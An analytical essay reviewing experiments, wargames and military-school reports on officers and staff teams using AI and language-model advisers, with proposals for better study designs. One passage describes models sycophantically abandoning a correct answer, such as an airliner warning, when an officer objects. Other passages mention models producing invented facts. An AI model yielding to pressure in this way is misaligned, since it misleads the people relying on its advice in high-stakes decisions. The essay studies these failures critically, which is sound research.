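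The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants chose correctly, but what the stranger was carrying often did. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted what they saw for themselves, and that the briefing, which warned that labels might be wrong, may have led some to ignore the labels altogether.

With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a real effect. In one of the four analyses, the margin of error for correct labels ranges from a drop of more than a quarter in the odds of a correct decision to more than a tripling. The labels also told participants little they could not see for themselves. Someone who can see a rifle loses nothing by ignoring a box around it labelled "rifle". The result would be more surprising if the machine had detected something the gunner could not see.

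### A false warning of nuclear attack

In the nuclear-warning experiment, run for an undergraduate thesis, people did follow a machine's advice and make a terrible decision. The 113 participants, most of whom had no relevant expertise, went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned the outcome.

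One group worked without a machine. The other two received a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although the experimenter had set its contents. In the first four crises, one of these two groups received only reliable assessments, while the other received one that was far too high.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the machine put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people who had only seen the machine succeed, 31.4% launched the strike, compared with 9.1% of those who had seen it fail and 8.8% of those without a machine. The groups were small, so the difference between 31.4% and 8.8% reflects about 11 people against 3.

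The machine based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that participants could see, so those who launched could have questioned it. Automation bias is therefore a fair description of their behavior, with two reservations. They had seen the machine succeed four times and had only about four seconds per indicator, so they had some reason to think it had read the data better than they had. Also, no group received the same warning from a human, who might have been just as persuasive. But even if the assessment was accurate, it left a one-in-three chance that no attack was coming, which is too much uncertainty to justify starting a nuclear war.

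Showing people a failure looks like an easy and effective way to train them, but it needs a better test. The machine's final recommendation was always wrong, so anyone who ignored it did well. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether the earlier failure taught people to check the advice or just to disregard it. A crew that had learned to disregard it would also miss a real attack. A better test would include a final crisis in which the machine was right and the indicators were hard to read.

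### Why the results differ

The nuclear-warning and Israeli results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. The nuclear-warning experiment compared machine advice with no advice, while *Black Box Warfare* compared machine advice with human advice. The same officers could produce both results if, for example, a machine's false alarm tripled the number who launched and the same alarm from a trusted colleague quadrupled it.

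The difficulty of checking the advice probably explains some of the other differences. The Australian gunners needed only to look at the stranger, and the labels had no detectable effect. The cadets had to match several shapes within ten seconds, and wrong advice misled them about 8% of the time. In the nuclear experiment, people had to weigh 25 indicators, and a reliable-looking machine raised the launch rate by almost 23 percentage points. This fits the idea that people rely on a machine when its advice is hard to check, but the three experiments differ in so many other ways that the pattern is only suggestive.

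The machine's record also seems to matter. The Australians had heard that their labels might be wrong, while the people who launched had seen only successes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is a problem for armed forces because improving a system also gives its users less practice at catching its mistakes.

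High stakes can make people either more or less willing to follow a machine's advice. The Israeli participants were most wary of the machine when many civilians might die, and refusing a strike was the cautious choice. In a nuclear warning, waiting could mean being struck first, so an anxious person might see obeying the machine as the cautious choice. Studies of crises should therefore include both advice to wait and advice to attack, and make both options look dangerous.

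The effect of training is harder to assess. The trainees in Australia and at West Point resisted wrong advice better than the mostly inexpert people in the nuclear experiment, but they also had easier tasks. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary them within one experiment. For example, they could give one group of officers advice from a machine with a perfect record and another group advice from a machine with a patchy one, and make some of the advice easy to check and some hard.

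### Advice that can argue

The cadets read a sentence stating that an algorithm had identified the aircraft as friendly or hostile. They never used a chatbot, although Defense One describes their errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". By contrast, a language model used by a military staff might write two pages on why a ship turned towards the coast, then defend that interpretation when an officer questions it.

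There are reasons to expect more over-reliance in that setting. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that models quickly produce a lot of text, which is tiring to check, and people mistake fluency and length for accuracy. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Some of them thought the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

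Conversation also allows an error that a fixed label cannot cause. Models tend to agree with users and sometimes abandon a correct answer when challenged. Suppose a model correctly warns that a radar contact may be an airliner. An officer who is convinced that it is a bomber objects, and the model changes its answer. The officer then takes the model's agreement as confirmation that the contact is a bomber. A researcher who looked only at the model's final answer would record an error of commission, although the officer's pressure produced the bad advice. A study of model advisers therefore needs to examine the whole conversation.

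On the other hand, asking questions could help an officer find a weak point in the advice, for example by asking which report a claim comes from and then reading it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can increase reliance on language models, whereas showing sources can help people reject wrong answers. If that holds for officers, an adviser that links each claim to the original message would be safer than one that writes a longer justification.

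A persuasive manner does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. Most people know their own views on charity, but few know what a foreign navy intends, so the result is a better guide to questions of value, such as how much risk to civilians to accept, than to questions of fact.

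Future experiments could also separate the effect of the words from the effect of knowing that a machine wrote them. Kahn and colleagues kept the advice the same and changed only whether it came from an algorithm or a human. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) uses the reverse design. Either a person or a language model tries to persuade the decision-maker, who knows the persuader only as "an advisor". A military study could combine the two designs by giving officers a human's or a model's argument under either label.

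Bias and aversion are also harder to identify in crisis decisions because many of the questions have no answer that anyone could look up. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* gives the example of what an enemy will do, which remains uncertain however good the system is. Researchers can mark a response as right or wrong when the question is whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, but they can't mark a recommendation to blockade a port that way.

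The officers who would handle such questions are also more senior than the cadets. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which asked about AI systems whose features varied at random. The officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when its use was non-lethal, when it was precise and under some human control, and when it had international oversight. This suggests that senior officers do not trust AI indiscriminately. However, the survey measured attitudes, and *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people's reliance on AI changed without a matching change in the trust they reported. The survey therefore cannot show how these officers would use a model's advice in a crisis.

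### From one officer to a staff

None of the military experiments shows how a group responds to bad advice. If three cadets independently assessed the same wrong suggestion, each with the 8.3% chance of following it that Kahn and colleagues estimated, a majority would follow it only about 2% of the time. But if one cadet read the suggestion and briefed the other two, who had no other source, all three would follow it 8.3% of the time. Real staffs often resemble the second case, since a commander depends on what the staff pass on and may never learn which sentences came from a model.

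Group discussion can remove errors or entrench them. One sceptic might persuade the others to check a claim, or might keep quiet because the commander likes the model's plan. The group might also anchor on the first option it sees, which was a concern in a game at the US Army War College. Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation's standing procedures could add errors by requiring staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed wrong advice would then be obeying orders, so training that officer to be more sceptical would not solve the problem. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory.

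## Staff teams working with a model

Researchers cannot predict how a staff will use a model by adding up its members' individual reactions, partly because group discussion does not reliably remove bias. Zhu and colleagues report that in the foreign-policy experiments they simulated, neither discussion among equals nor consultation with advisers significantly reduced the biases that people showed when deciding alone. In another experiment they cite, groups initially judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and then revised that view less when new information arrived. If staffs behave the same way, a team that has adopted a model's reading of a crisis may keep it longer than an officer working alone would.

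A staff also divides up its information. The logistics officer knows how much fuel is left, the intelligence officer knows what is in the intercepts, and a good plan may need both facts. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether a language model could help people pool what they know. They gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision with three candidates. Each member had some facts that everyone shared and some that nobody else had, and each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate. In some groups, a model followed the chat, summarised it, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. It did not know the right answer. All three members chose correctly in 15 of the 46 groups without a model (32.6%), 26 of the 46 where each member had a private assistant (56.5%), and 26 of the 46 where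 the group shared one (56.5%).

The task was a low-stakes choice with a right answer, and the model managed the discussion instead of advising on the decision. The measure also counted a group as correct only if it was unanimous. Groups with a model were much more likely to be unanimous, so part of the gain may come from more agreement rather than better judgment. In a crisis, the same effect could help a team agree on a bad plan.

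### One piece of advice, from prompt to commander

Suppose a neighbouring country moves two brigades towards the border, and a commander wants to know by noon whether this is an exercise or the start of an attack. An intelligence officer asks a model.

The officer writes a prompt and picks the reports to attach. A prompt that asks how the enemy will attack assumes that it will, even if the commander wanted to know whether it would. A colleague who read the prompt could notice this, but later readers may see only the answer. The amount of detail in the prompt can also affect the answer. In an exercise at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, students had a model work out the results of their plan. When they described every friendly action in detail, the results kept favouring their own side. According to Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*,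 a shorter prompt with only the main effort and key tasks gave results that the students judged far more realistic.

When a model says that a military movement is probably an exercise, the officer using it has to decide whether to believe it. In *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction*, Aich reports that good planners among the students at the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Warfare School spotted invented facts and weak assumptions, while weaker planners often struggled to see serious flaws in products that looked polished. At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found that students were more likely to use a model outside their own specialty. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use one when assigned to logistics or information planning. Together, these observations suggest that the officers most likely to consult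 a model are often the least able to check its answers.

If the officer accepts the model's answer, it goes into a draft intelligence estimate, where "probably an exercise" may become "an exercise". When several models pass work to each other, this can happen at more points. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which two students built AI agents to do mission analysis, the stage of planning where a staff works out what its orders require. A final agent turned the other agents' output into slides without access to the original documents, and the briefing lacked risk assessments. The article attributes this to gaps in the instructions, but an agent that never sees the orders also has little chance of noticing what is missing.

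When colleagues then read the draft, a logistics officer who knows that the brigades have brought three weeks of ammunition could catch the mistake, because the officer learned that fact independently of the model. But challenging a draft takes time. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* reports an Army operations officer's remark that a staff short of people or experience often finds it easier "to edit than create". Someone who edits a draft may fix its details without considering a different plan.

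Asking the same model again is a weak check on its first answer. In the exercise with the long and short prompts, the model predicted that a friendly battalion would keep 75% of its strength while cutting a larger enemy force to 40%. The staff thought this too optimistic. The model pointed to the available air and artillery support, so the students reran the turn with weaker support, and the friendly figure fell to between 55% and 70%. The article concludes that the model's logic was sound and that the staff had overlooked something. That may be right, but the rerun showed only that the model was consistent, since a model that overrated air support would have produced the same pattern. To find out whether the model had corrected the staff's mistake or just persuaded them, the students needed a source other than the model, such as a conventional combat simulation.

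Finally, the commander hears a two-minute summary. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, writes about this step from experience as a planner at US Forces Japan, where the staff used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven system. Denzel has seen staffs accept a model's coherent recommendation in place of a decision. A tidy plan can hide that nobody has chosen which objective matters most. Denzel's team found it more useful to have the model describe the command's role in several ways. They noted where each description broke down and took those conflicts to the commander instead of a single best version.

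A study should follow the model's advice from the first reader through to the commander, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the first reader catches half of the model's wrong answers, colleagues catch 40% of the rest, and the commander catches 20% of what remains. Out of 100 wrong answers, 24 get through. If a polished draft halves the shares that colleagues and the commander catch, to 20% and 10%, 36 get through. An experiment that tested only the first reader would produce the same result in both cases.

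### What the military schools have seen

The most critical accounts come from the US Army War College, which used a wargame to test Scale AI's Donovan system in May 2025. Two of the college's researchers wrote up the test in "Centaur in Training". The US Army War College's *Issue Papers* describe the game as the first classified wargame focused on war plans at the level of a theater army, the headquarters for land forces across a whole region. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them. It also reasoned poorly about geography and could not recall earlier rounds unless someone managed its memory. The contract did not pay for further development, so the faults remained. The game was mainly a test of the tool, and its findings about arithmetic are probably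 out of date, since newer systems can run code to do such sums.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game played on 18 July 2025 by a team on a course for theater army staff officers. The team had access to Donovan, which ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a classified network. The players asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan ignored limits on resources but looked sound, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, they realised that it would not work, but one member still defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

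That remark is good evidence of automation bias in one officer, but weaker evidence of it in the team, which did find the flaw and might have clung just as firmly to a colleague's first idea. Because of what had happened in earlier games, the organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset. Making a team wait may do little good unless it has to write down its own plan in the meantime.

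In a class exercise on 1 July, students on the basic course for Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack with advice from the model. Their final policy was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. The exercise can't show whether the advice made their policy more or less aggressive, because there is no record of what they would have proposed without it. They might have chosen an even more cautious policy, in which case the model's advice moved them towards escalation.

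Wilcox and Metcalf draw a different lesson from the exercise, which is that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent and that no amount of prompting would help. Their evidence is that neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan, which the lead instructor thought was an important omission. One exercise with an older model cannot support such a broad claim. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not report anyone asking the model what the students had overlooked. They themselves call the evidence from both games "anecdotal and experiential".

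The Marine Corps accounts are more mixed. In the 2024–25 academic year, the Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a model to use in four planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys and the supplier's usage data, which show how much students used the model but not whether their plans improved. Students used it most in the early stages, while working out what the mission demanded. Those who kept using it reported better answers, perhaps because only the more skilled or patient students persisted. Many students were inexperienced with the tool, grew frustrated, and often asked one another instead.

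Chapa and Cantu see this as a problem and want teams to consult the model at fixed checkpoints. That might improve planning, but a study that forces officers to use the model will exaggerate its influence if they would otherwise ignore it for most of a crisis.

The Expeditionary Warfare School had more success, partly because students built their own tools. One tool cut the time needed to draw up command-and-control diagrams from hours to 20 or 30 minutes, so teams could offer a commander several arrangements instead of one. The students Aich describes were unusually motivated, though. Of the 23 who volunteered for the course, 13 finished, and they put in 10 to 80 hours of extra work.

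The most favourable reports come from the Army Command and General Staff College. On 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 officers played through their plans with a model that worked out the result of each turn. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* reports nine turns in under three hours, compared with one or two for teams working by hand. Nine appears to be the total for both groups, which would mean four or five turns each. In the sixth turn, the model flagged a fuel shortage at a staging base that the logistics team had missed. The officers also corrected the model, for example by making enemy missiles deadlier when it underestimated them. The article also reports that the groups identified 40% more risks and possible developments than the teams working by hand.

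Here the model served mostly as an umpire, not an adviser, although its fuel warning is the kind of help a staff would want. The extra turns are valuable only if the model's results are roughly right. If it had underestimated the missiles and nobody had noticed, the officers would have practised the same mistake in every turn. Some of the people who wrote the article also built the tool, so they are not neutral judges of it.

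The mission-analysis experiment at the same college compared 14 students working in the usual way with the two who built agents. The larger group took about five hours, while the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. The article rates the pair's briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depend on maps and diagrams. Because the human briefing is the top of that scale, the score can't show where the agents did better, even though the article says they wrote clearer mission statements. With only two people using agents, the experiment also provides little evidence of how a full staff would challenge the advice.

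The college came closest to testing a model adviser when a student group without an intelligence officer used Claude in that role. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) reports that the group gave Claude 40 injects, the new reports that organisers give players during an exercise, and had it judge which of five plans the enemy was following. Claude's final estimate was 60–65% for one plan and 30–35% for another. The students gave more weight than Claude did to the enemy's bridging equipment, which pointed to the second plan. They kept Claude's assessment unchanged as a second opinion to argue with throughout. Noll and McConnell believe that these arguments deepened the students' understanding, but they do not report which assessment proved correct, so it is unclear whether the students had noticed an error by Claude or made one themselves.

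A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used models in a large field exercise in April 2026, with a separate bot for each staff section. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said it could send out a first warning of a new mission in under half an hour, and that its battalions had their defensive orders 72 hours ahead. They used the time to rehearse and build more obstacles. But the brigade did not let the models develop courses of action, because Bell thinks they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". This is a commander's view of his own unit, and there was no similar brigade for comparison.

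Bell's division of labour may explain much of the disagreement between the schools. The favourable reports are mostly about drafting, sorting reports and working out results, while the War College's worst case began when a team asked the model for the plan itself. Both could be right, but finding out would take a study that varied the task. Even Scale AI, in *Agentic Warfare*, says that pilot projects of this kind have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchasing.

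### Speed, groupthink and perception

For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) brought together experts on technology and the region to talk through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, with an imaginary AI adviser helping the American government. The discussion produced some broader claims, which are best treated as hypotheses to test because they did not come from an experiment.

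AI could slow decisions down. When the experts heard that an AI had recommended military options, they wanted to know how it worked before trusting it, and they still wanted to hear from the human specialists. A model also produces more material for people to check. The fast turns and early orders in the Army's reports do not refute this, because they mostly measure how quickly a staff produces something. An experiment could record both when the first draft is ready and when the commander decides, since a model might speed up the draft without leading to an earlier decision.

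Chivvis and Kavanagh predict that a model could reduce groupthink by widening the range of options and questioning shared assumptions, or worsen it if people defer to the model, especially when time is short. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Córdova and colleagues found some support for the first prediction, but their model had instructions to draw out quiet members and argue against early agreement. Donovan's first plan had the opposite effect on the team at the War College. To test both predictions, researchers could use the same model in every game and vary its instructions, so that it recommends a plan to some teams and only criticises the plans that other teams make. They could then compare how many options each team seriously considered and how often someone objected.

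Chivvis and Kavanagh also worry that overconfidence in AI could make a malfunction look like a planned attack, since people already tend to see an opponent's actions as more deliberate than they are. They cite an experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. A study could give every team the same ambiguous incident, tell half of them that the adversary uses AI, and record whether the model's advice mentions a possible accident. If it doesn't, researchers could check whether anyone on the team raises the possibility.

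They also expect the agency that builds an AI system to gain influence over decisions, and they think people's prior experience with the system may determine whether it helps or harms. Both depend on how an organisation sets up its staff, so a researcher has to decide who controls the model and how well the players know it before a game can start.

### Choices a designer has to fix

**Team size and experience.** A team of three is cheap to run, but each member has to cover several jobs. At the Marine college, students in small teams often worked outside their specialty and relied on the model more than in the large final exercise. Results from small teams may therefore overstate how much a full staff would rely on it. Six to ten players might be a reasonable compromise, with at least one qualified officer each for intelligence, operations and logistics. Experience in the assigned role matters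 more than rank, since a senior pilot may be no better than a student at checking a fuel estimate.

**Who operates the model.** In the November exercise at the Army college, an operator entered each turn for the group. This gives researchers a clean record, but everyone else receives the answer second-hand. If every player has access, more people can question the model directly, but more unchecked text can enter the plan by different routes. Researchers should match the arrangement to the headquarters they are studying and save every prompt either way.

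**Whether the team thinks first.** Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they take it to a model. Asking each member for a private judgement first would also show researchers which way the team was leaning before it saw any advice. But writing down a judgement may make people more attached to it, and real staffs may well turn to the model first. A sensible design would have some teams write down their judgements first and let others use the model from the start. The unassisted teams should be split in the same way, with only some writing down their judgements first, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of doing so for an effect of the model.

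*US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that the officers in the November exercise had two hours of instruction in using AI, writing prompts and overriding the output. That may be enough to learn how to operate a tool, but not to learn where it fails. If the teams have never used the model, the study will measure their first encounter with it, which is a poor guide to how a headquarters that uses it every day would perform. A practice crisis beforehand would help, provided that the model gets some things right and some wrong.

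One design choice is whether every cell (a section of the staff, such as intelligence or logistics) uses the same model. When two cells reach the same judgement separately, the commander has more reason to trust it. If both took it from the same model, they share its mistakes, but their agreement looks the same to the commander. Noll and McConnell are working on a version in which one copy of Claude acts as chief of staff and assigns work to other copies. Researchers could start with the same model in every cell, which is simple to run, and then give the intelligence cell a different one to see whether the staff catches more mistakes.

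## Comparing assisted teams with unassisted teams

The Army strategists at the War College settled on a milder policy than the model had first recommended, but nobody could say what they would have proposed without the model. To find out, researchers need to give the same crisis to other teams that have no model.

Researchers want to subtract the average outcome of similar unassisted teams from the average outcome of the assisted teams. The outcome can be anything they can record for every team, such as whether it escalated, how long it took to decide, or how many of its plans would have worked. Making the teams similar is the hard part, because if keen volunteers get the model and everyone else goes without, the difference may come from the volunteers. Assigning teams at random solves this on average, since only chance then decides which group gets the more cautious or more skilled players.

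Studies often compare the model with either the unassisted or the assisted teams, instead of comparing the two groups of teams with each other. In the earlier worked example, unassisted teams escalated in 20% of games, assisted teams escalated in 30%, and the model recommended escalation in 60%. Giving teams the adviser therefore raised their rate of escalation by 10 points, which is the figure a commander needs when deciding whether to install the model. The model's rate was 40 points higher than the unassisted teams', which sounds alarming, and 30 points higher than the assisted teams', which sounds as if human judgement kept the model in check.

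### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has come close to measuring this effect in its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, military operators test tools that software developers build for one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. The tasks are narrower than a political crisis, and it isn't clear from the published accounts which tools use language models.

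DASH 3 took place in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British operators. Seven development teams built tools for drafting courses of action. According to the Air Force figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best one scored 97%.

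Those figures compare a tool with people, not people who had the tool with people who didn't. The operators did also work with the tools, and one of them, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" that made a good foundation. But Henley gives no score for the plans that operators and tools produced together, and the published figures are compatible with several results. If operators had used the best tool's plan half the time and their own plan otherwise, about 73% of the plans would have been viable. If they had used the tool's plan only one time in ten, the figure would have been 53%. It might even have fallen below 48% if checking the tool's output had left them too little time to think.

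The conditions also favoured the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained that the operators had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics, and the people often forgot or misremembered it. The company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written guidance so that its software could read them. A real crisis is also stressful and unfamiliar, so testing people under those conditions was reasonable, but some of the gap may come from the tidier data, which would have helped people too.

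Picking the best of seven tools also inflates the figure. Suppose all seven were equally good, each producing viable plans 85% of the time, and judges marked 20 plans from each. Some tools would score higher than others by luck, and the best would score about 95% on average. The Air Force also compared its best tool with typical human performance, when the best human crew might have scored well above 48% too. Choosing the best tool is reasonable, since a buyer would do the same, but the Air Force would need to test it again on new problems before quoting its score.

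Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how the other six tools scored, how many plans the judges marked, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Ohlund also said that the tools were "up to 90% faster", which would mean they took about two minutes rather than less than one. The 49-point gap is hard to interpret without the underlying data.

DASH 1, in April 2025, had a more useful design because it compared assisted with unassisted people. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software, and made decisions seven times faster with the software. But everyone used the software second, after they had practised. Half the crews could have started with the software, and each scenario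 could have been used in both conditions, so that practice and difficulty affected both conditions equally. Crews that began with the software might still have carried ideas from it into their unassisted run. Using separate crews for each condition avoids that problem but requires more people.

The other DASH 1 results are easy to misread. According to the official account, the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* attributes the first result to the people instead, reporting a doubling of the problems that "humans were able to address".

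In DASH 2 in the summer of 2025, the tools matched weapons to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes human-only teams competing against human-machine teams. This is the right comparison, but the published results mostly describe the tools. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that they made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost 17 hours to check 6,000 solutions. In practice, the outcome therefore depends on which few solutions the tool ranks highest and whether the team notices anything wrong with them.

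Major General Robert Claude said that the tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while people wrote three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the tools' plans would work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle. Claude gave the example of a tool that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather. Such errors don't contradict the claim that the tools were as accurate as people, since people make mistakes too. However, colleagues may be better at catching a familiar human mistake than an odd one in an otherwise competent plan. To find out, the Air Force would have to score the plans that teams chose.

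The accounts of the 2026 experiments contain even fewer numbers. In May, the MASH event combined tools for the three steps covered by the 2025 sprints. In Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now finish five or six. By then, the team had another week of practice, and developers sitting behind the operators had been adapting the tools to their requests. Sochia's figure also measures speed, not quality. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund says analysts are still working on the data and early trends show faster decisions.

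Another DASH in July compared baseline runs with and without the companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no results from it, but the Air Force presumably has the figures, since its software now assesses each run as it happens. Ohlund wants the series to move on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those would be more like a crisis, but judges would find it much harder to mark answers as valid or invalid.

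### A blind test and a game with two councils

An earlier Pentagon exercise used blind assessment, a precaution that none of the DASH accounts mention. The exercise was GIDE 9, held in early 2024 as part of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series that connects military headquarters around the world. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tested generative AI to draft supply plans* reports that one team of staff officers used a generative AI tool for a logistics task, another used the traditional process, and the assessors did not know which team had produced which work. This single-blind design stops assessors' opinions of AI from affecting the marks.

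Blinding can fail if assessors recognize a model's writing style in the assisted team's plans. Researchers could copy all the plans into one template and, at the end, ask the assessors to guess which came from the assisted team. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding worked.

Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran GIDE, said the tool had "a lot of value" for certain uses, but Breaking Defense's article contains no scores. It is also unclear how many pairs of teams took part. With only one pair, one team's plan might be better just because that team had the better logistics officer.

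George Mason University's game of December 2023 compared a council of people with a council played entirely by GPT-4, so it had no assisted team. Both councils faced the same crisis in the Taiwan Strait, and a separate group of people played China and responded to each council in turn. In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) found that the human council was more aggressive. It threatened force, carried out cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 mostly tried to limit the confrontation. The group playing China backed down against the human council, but against GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for invading Taiwan.

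Jaffer and Jones think the difference in signals influenced China's players, but the comparison does not establish that GPT-4's caution encouraged China to attack. Each council played only once. The China players were Americans who took part in some of the human council's conversations, so they knew more about that council than the other. And because China reacted to each council's moves, the two councils were soon dealing with different crises.

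The discussion afterwards is more useful for designing a study of advisers. GPT-4 had suggested ideas the people never considered, such as evacuation plans and a campaign to win public support. The people said they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI assistant had raised them. People can be wrong about what they would have done, so a study of assisted teams would need to test this. If staff would have had the same effect as an AI assistant, the benefit comes from having more advice, whether or not a machine provides it.

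### Wargames as experiments

Experimental wargames are a better precedent for such a study. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers assigned the teams at random to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear missiles, another was vulnerable to such a weapon, a third had both, and a control group had neither. Each team chose its response from a list of 16 actions, first in a tense stand-off and then after an invasion.

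The teams had no live opponent, and nobody worked out the consequences of their first plan. The invasion went ahead whatever they had done. This made the exercise less realistic than the George Mason game, but it meant that differences between the groups could not come from opponents playing differently.

No team used nuclear weapons in the stand-off. After the invasion, 21% of the teams with only the cyber weapon used them, compared with 11% of those that also had the vulnerability and none of those without the cyber weapon. Players' explanations in surveys and written plans suggested overconfidence in the cyber weapon. If the groups were equal in size, 21% is only about six teams, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

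A study of model advisers could keep this design and vary the adviser instead of the weapon. But in Schneider and colleagues' study, slightly over 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway after the invasion. Officers in an unassisted team might likewise consult a chatbot on their phones, which would make the adviser's effect look smaller than it is. Researchers should therefore take away the phones and ask afterwards whether anyone used AI.

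The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, scripted the rival's moves in the 2023 games described in its *Algorithmic Stability*. This was a compromise between a live opponent and none. The script escalated over three rounds, from a crisis to large conventional strikes. Players thought the rival was responding to them, but every group faced the same sequence. A script like this lets researchers see how advice affects a team over several turns while keeping assisted and unassisted teams in the same crisis.

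The 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, were randomly assigned to two groups. Only one group knew how much AI the rival had. The groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the last round, however, the group without this information chose significantly more aggressive conventional attacks.

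CSIS's conclusion that "AI/ML does not pose risks on its own" is far too strong. With 29 players, even a large effect could fail to reach statistical significance. The players in each group also talked to one another, so one persuasive person could have shifted the whole group's answers. And the experiment varied what players knew about the enemy's AI, so it doesn't show what happens when their own side has a model adviser.

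### Choosing the comparison groups

Comparing assisted teams with unassisted teams shows whether the adviser changes decisions, but not why. Assisted teams have a model, but they also have better-organised information and, in effect, an extra member, and any of these could explain a difference. Other comparison groups can separate these explanations. Suppose researchers add a false report of an attack to a simulated crisis and count how many teams recognise that it is false. The results in this table are invented.

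| Group | Share that see through the false report |
|---|---|
| Team with no adviser | 40% |
| Team with a checklist and a search tool | 52% |
| Team with an extra human analyst | 58% |
| Team with a model adviser | 60% |
| Model alone | 70% |

The model adviser raises the share by 20 points, but a checklist and a search tool raise it by 12, so much simpler software might provide more than half of the benefit. The search tool should cover exactly the documents that the model has, and the checklist should prompt the team to take steps such as looking for a second source. In DASH 3, a group of people with the cleaned-up spreadsheets would have allowed the same kind of comparison.

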